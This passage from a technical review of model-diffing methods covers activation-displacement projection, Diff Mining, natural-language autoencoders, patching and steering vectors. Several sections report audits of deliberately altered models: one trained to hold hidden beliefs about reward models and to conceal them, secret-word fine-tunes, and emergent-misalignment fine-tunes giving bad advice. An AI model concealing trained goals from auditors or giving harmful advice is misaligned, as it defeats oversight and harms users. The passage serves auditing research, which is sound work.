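The tokens show what the mean displacement resembles, but not whether the fine-tuned model makes any use of it. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the mean displacement with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′

Here P projects on the direction of the mean displacement, and I − P keeps everything at right angles to it. Since h′ = h + δ, this is the same as

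h̃ = h′ − P δ

so the operation removes exactly as much of each token's displacement as lies along the chosen direction. Suppose h = (3, 4), h′ = (5, 7) and the direction is (1, 0). The replacement gives (3, 7). Setting the first coordinate to zero, a more common way of removing a direction, would give (0, 7) and also delete what the original model had there.

The researchers did this at every token in three false-fact fine-tunes of each of three small models, and measured how much the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) changed. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose in all three models, so they do use this direction to predict such text. On ordinary text, the loss fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, so the direction was making their predictions worse. The researchers interpret this as overfitting. Every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so a model can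 lower its loss by always representing that subject, even when the text is about something else.

The control vectors were 64 differences between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. This was a good choice because the model is likely to use these directions, whereas random vectors tend to be an unusually mild comparison. Replacing activations along the control vectors had an effect close to zero, except in Gemma 3 1B, where any replacement was somewhat disruptive, probably because fine-tuning had moved the activations further. On ordinary text, Gemma's loss rose slightly, about as much as it did with the control vectors, so the test can't confirm overfitting for this model.

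Loss is an average over all tokens in a document, so the increase on the fine-tuning documents could come mainly from words that any text about baking contains. The model might still treat the false facts as true after the replacement, and testing that would require asking it questions about them.

### Fine-tunes without a readable direction

If overfitting to one subject creates the readable direction, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in as many as 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even one web text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. At a ratio of one to one, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2.

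How well the models learned the false facts matters more for auditing. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of added text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This reduction in learning was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. A model can therefore learn most of what its trainers intended and leave little trace in the mean displacement, so the absence of a readable direction is not good evidence that the model is unchanged.

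Chat tuning, a more extreme case, turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, yet *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports minimal or no detectable traces after such broad fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a whole field, which is narrower than chat tuning but broader than training on a few false facts, left weaker traces that the method could partly detect. The high success rate on the 33 models is therefore better evidence about narrow fine-tunes, which researchers often build for experiments, than about the training that commercial models go through.

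### Reading the change from the output

Logits may be a better source of the same information. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's, by default at the first 30 positions of 1,000 unrelated texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The method doesn't need hidden activations, but it needs logits for the whole vocabulary, and the two models must divide text into the same tokens.

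Diff Mining still measures displacement, but at the very end of the network. If fine-tuning hasn't changed the unembedding matrix, the logit differences are that matrix times the difference between the two normalised final activations. The main change is that Diff Mining counts how many lists a token appears on, whereas the Activation Difference Lens takes an average. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "chocolate" by 3, but only in 2 percent of contexts. The average rise is 0.06, which is easy to miss. But with 30,000 positions, "chocolate" can appear on as many as 600 lists, compared with about 30 by chance for a token in a vocabulary of 100,000.

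Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models with different amounts of added web text, from none to twice the number of fine-tuning documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and agents that received its tokens got higher grades. Three of the four researchers also worked on the Activation Difference Lens, so they are unlikely to have run it badly.

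They also tried a harder case, a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One of the beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model was then trained further to hide these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The method's findings depend on the texts used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which match a belief about Spanish answers.

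Some of the matches are loose, though. Kocher and colleagues count "math" as a match for the belief that reward models give high scores to answers that reassure users that math can be difficult. Someone with the list of 52 beliefs can make that connection, but an auditor who sees only "math" could hardly guess it. Tokens tend to reveal the subject of a change but not what the model now does with it. They can also reflect the format of the training data. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens from a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

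### Putting displacements into words

A sentence could convey more than a list of tokens. A *natural-language autoencoder* is a pair of models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both are rewarded more the closer the rebuilt vector's direction is to the original's. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied existing autoencoders of this kind to displacements. These autoencoders had been trained only on single activations of the original models, so they might not have been able to describe differences.

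The researchers first tested whether descriptions follow vector arithmetic within one model. They combined the activations for words in an analogy, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and asked for a description of the result. At the most informative token, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions contained the expected fourth word, while the subtracted word almost never appeared. Even when descriptions of the third word's activation alone never mentioned the expected word, 77 to 82 percent of descriptions of the combined vector did. This is good evidence that the autoencoders can describe differences, at least between words.

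Blasi Núñez and colleagues then studied models with a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. For most of these models, at least some descriptions of the displacement contained the secret word, although none of the prompts mentioned it. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that opens every chat. The displacement there is the same whatever the user asks, so each model's result depends on a single vector and is mostly all or nothing. They also checked how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of the other models. "Book" appeared for all of them and "song" for many, so finding either word in a description is weak evidence that it is the model's secret word.

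The same study measured how far the secret-word fine-tunes moved activations. It rescaled activations to equal length and divided the squared distance between the two models' activations by the typical squared spread across neutral prompts. The median ratio was 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts about the secret word and 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts. In terms of distance rather than squared distance, activations moved about 1.6 to 2.3 times as far on prompts about the secret word as on neutral ones. Even a very narrow fine-tune therefore moved activations noticeably on unrelated text.

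Emergent misalignment was harder to put into words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same grading procedure as before on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. They included activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and a chat-only agent with five prompts:

| Fine-tune | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
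| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that use displacements beat the chat-only agent on average, but three fine-tunes of one model are too few to rank the methods reliably. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to begin with the genre of a text, such as a blog article, and to mention finance only in passing, so the agent took the genre for the main finding. An autoencoder can also stop working if fine-tuning goes too far. The one for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

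### Shared directions in emergent misalignment

The direction of displacement may also help explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one subject changes answers about others. If the fine-tune moves activations the same way on all prompts, bad behaviour could spread to unrelated subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that displacements on training prompts overlap with those on unrelated test prompts, which fits this explanation. They also added the mean displacement from the training prompts to the original model's activations on test prompts. At layer 32 of 64, this brought the activations closer in direction to the fine-tuned model's. At layer 64, there were exceptions.

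That result concerns activations only. All three setups in the displacement analysis used harmful training data, so harmless fine-tuning might move activations in much the same way. Harmful and harmless data are also not clearly distinct. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and even this caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-voted answers did. The displacement analysis also covers only one family of models, trained with LoRA.

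A shared direction can't fully explain what changed, because the same fine-tune affects some prompts much more than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to use only activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answer to each prompt would be afterward. In the original instruction-tuned models, these activations explained 22 to 52 percent of the variation. The effect of a displacement therefore seems to depend partly on where the activation starts, which a displacement vector doesn't include. The prediction might also rely on something simple, such as the subject of the question.

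### Patching one model's activations into another

Activation patching tests the effect of a displacement more directly. It runs both models on the same text and, at a chosen layer, replaces the reference model's activation h with the changed model's activation h′. Since h′ = h + δ, patching adds each token's own displacement, whereas steering adds the same vector to every token. If patching transfers a behaviour but steering with the mean displacement doesn't, the behaviour depends on the part of the displacement that varies between tokens or prompts.

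Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base model. The test data were 80 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked by people as better. For each pair, Chaudhury measured

log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer)

and recorded how much this margin changed when a single layer had the tuned model's activations. The increase was largest in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16. Patching in the opposite direction changed little, as did patching in random noise or the base model's own activations. Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a few middle layers.

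There are reasons to doubt this conclusion. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at every token, the result is the same as attaching the tuned model's lower layers to the base model's upper layers. The curve then compares different places to join the two models and doesn't isolate the effect of single layers. A patch after the last layer should reproduce the tuned model almost exactly, so if late patches have little effect, the tuned model can't have a much larger margin than the base model. The peak in the middle may then come from the mismatch between the two halves.

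The low-rank test suggests the same thing. Chaudhury kept only the four strongest directions of the tuned activations and got the full effect (161.6 against 160.3). Four directions can hold very little of what distinguishes one text from another, so it's surprising that they would be enough to transfer human preferences. A simpler explanation is that the patch disrupts the model, which could produce a large margin when the answers differ in length. If the log probabilities are sums over tokens, and the patch lowers each token's log probability by 1, the margin rises by 160 whenever the worse answer is 160 tokens longer. The noise control rules this out only if the noise disrupted the model in a similar way.

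Chaudhury also used LASSO regression to predict the effect of patching from the length of the displacement at each layer. Only layer 8 received a non-zero weight, and Chaudhury takes this as confirmation. But the weight is negative (−0.18), so a longer displacement at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related variables and set the weights of the others to zero, and displacements at neighbouring layers are closely related by construction.

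Patching smaller parts of the model avoids some of these problems. One can replace only what a single MLP or attention head adds to the residual stream and leave the rest of the reference model's activation unchanged. This shows which components carry a change, provided that patching the same number of randomly chosen components has less effect.

### When one constant vector is enough

Patching adds a different displacement at every token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead used a single vector, the same at every token, in place of a whole fine-tune. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and added a vector to each model's residual stream after one layer. They trained the vector with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks.

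Vectors at most layers improved accuracy. In earlier work, vectors at all layers together had matched full fine-tuning. No single vector matched that combination when the models sampled their answers at random, but several did when the models always chose the most likely token. In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training.

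When Sinii and colleagues multiplied the last-layer vector by the unembedding matrix, the top token was "To", and in practice the vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with that word. They then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, which raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model, where the last-layer vector helped less, the word was "Step".

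Decoding the vector identified the right word, but nobody could have inferred from "To" that the model had become better at mathematics without the experiment that changed the prompt. The experiment also shows that a constant vector suits a change that is the same on every prompt, such as starting every answer the same way. It doesn't suit learning 20 unrelated facts, because each question requires a different shift. In terms of the earlier identity for squared displacement, a constant vector can reproduce ‖mean δ‖² but not the part that varies between inputs. This limit applies to the layer that receives the vector and not necessarily to the output, because later layers can turn a constant shift into different effects on different prompts.

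Even a change to the opening word doesn't match the vector perfectly, since the vector acts at every token and the opening word comes only once. This could be why adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector when Llama always chose its most likely token.

Sinii and colleagues also tracked the displacement caused by each vector through later layers. One layer later, the displacement still pointed in nearly the same direction on all tokens, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to its average. But it was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at those later layers. By the end of the network, the mean displacements caused by vectors at different layers had become similar. In the Qwen model, their pairwise cosines were at least 0.75, except for those involving the last-layer vector, which were about 0.21. Two changes can therefore cause nearly orthogonal displacements at a middle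 layer and still push the final activation in much the same direction.

A vector's effect also depends on the model it is added to. The researchers trained vectors at all layers of one model and added them to a closely related model with the same architecture. They measured the resulting gain as a percentage of the gain from the second model's own vectors. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B achieved 94 percent of that gain in the instruction-tuned version. At 7 billion parameters, vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned version worse (−34 percent).

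A trained vector also differs from a measured displacement because it can be any vector that raises the reward. Finding one shows that a constant shift can produce the improvement, but full fine-tuning may have produced it in another way. One could test this by adding the fully fine-tuned model's mean displacement to the original model's activations.

### What an intervention adds

Suppose the displacement of a medical fine-tune has a cosine of 0.6 with a direction for bad advice, while harmless medical fine-tunes have cosines of around 0.05. Even without an intervention, this is good evidence that the fine-tune moved activations towards those that accompany bad advice, and that the medical subject matter doesn't explain the shift. But it doesn't show that later layers use the part of the displacement along that direction, because the bad advice in the model's answers could come from another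 part of δ or from changes to the weights of later layers.

Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and adding it to the reference model tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour. One test can succeed when the other fails. If either of two directions is enough to cause bad advice and the fine-tune has introduced both, adding one to the reference model will cause bad advice, but removing one from the fine-tuned model won't stop it, because the other is still there. If bad advice requires both directions, removing either one stops it, but adding only one to the reference model has no effect. So when only one test succeeds, the direction still matters, and which test succeeds suggests how it combines with other directions.

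Both tests can also succeed for the wrong reason. Adding any large vector disturbs a model. If adding the direction for bad advice reduces the number of safe answers from 19 out of 20 to 12, and adding a control vector of the same length reduces it to 14, most of the drop comes from the disturbance. Removing the direction can stop bad advice by making the model incoherent, so one also has to test unrelated abilities. If the test only compares the logits of a safe and an unsafe answer, the gap can close without any change in what the model writes, because a third answer may have a higher logit than both, so one also has to read the text the model produces.
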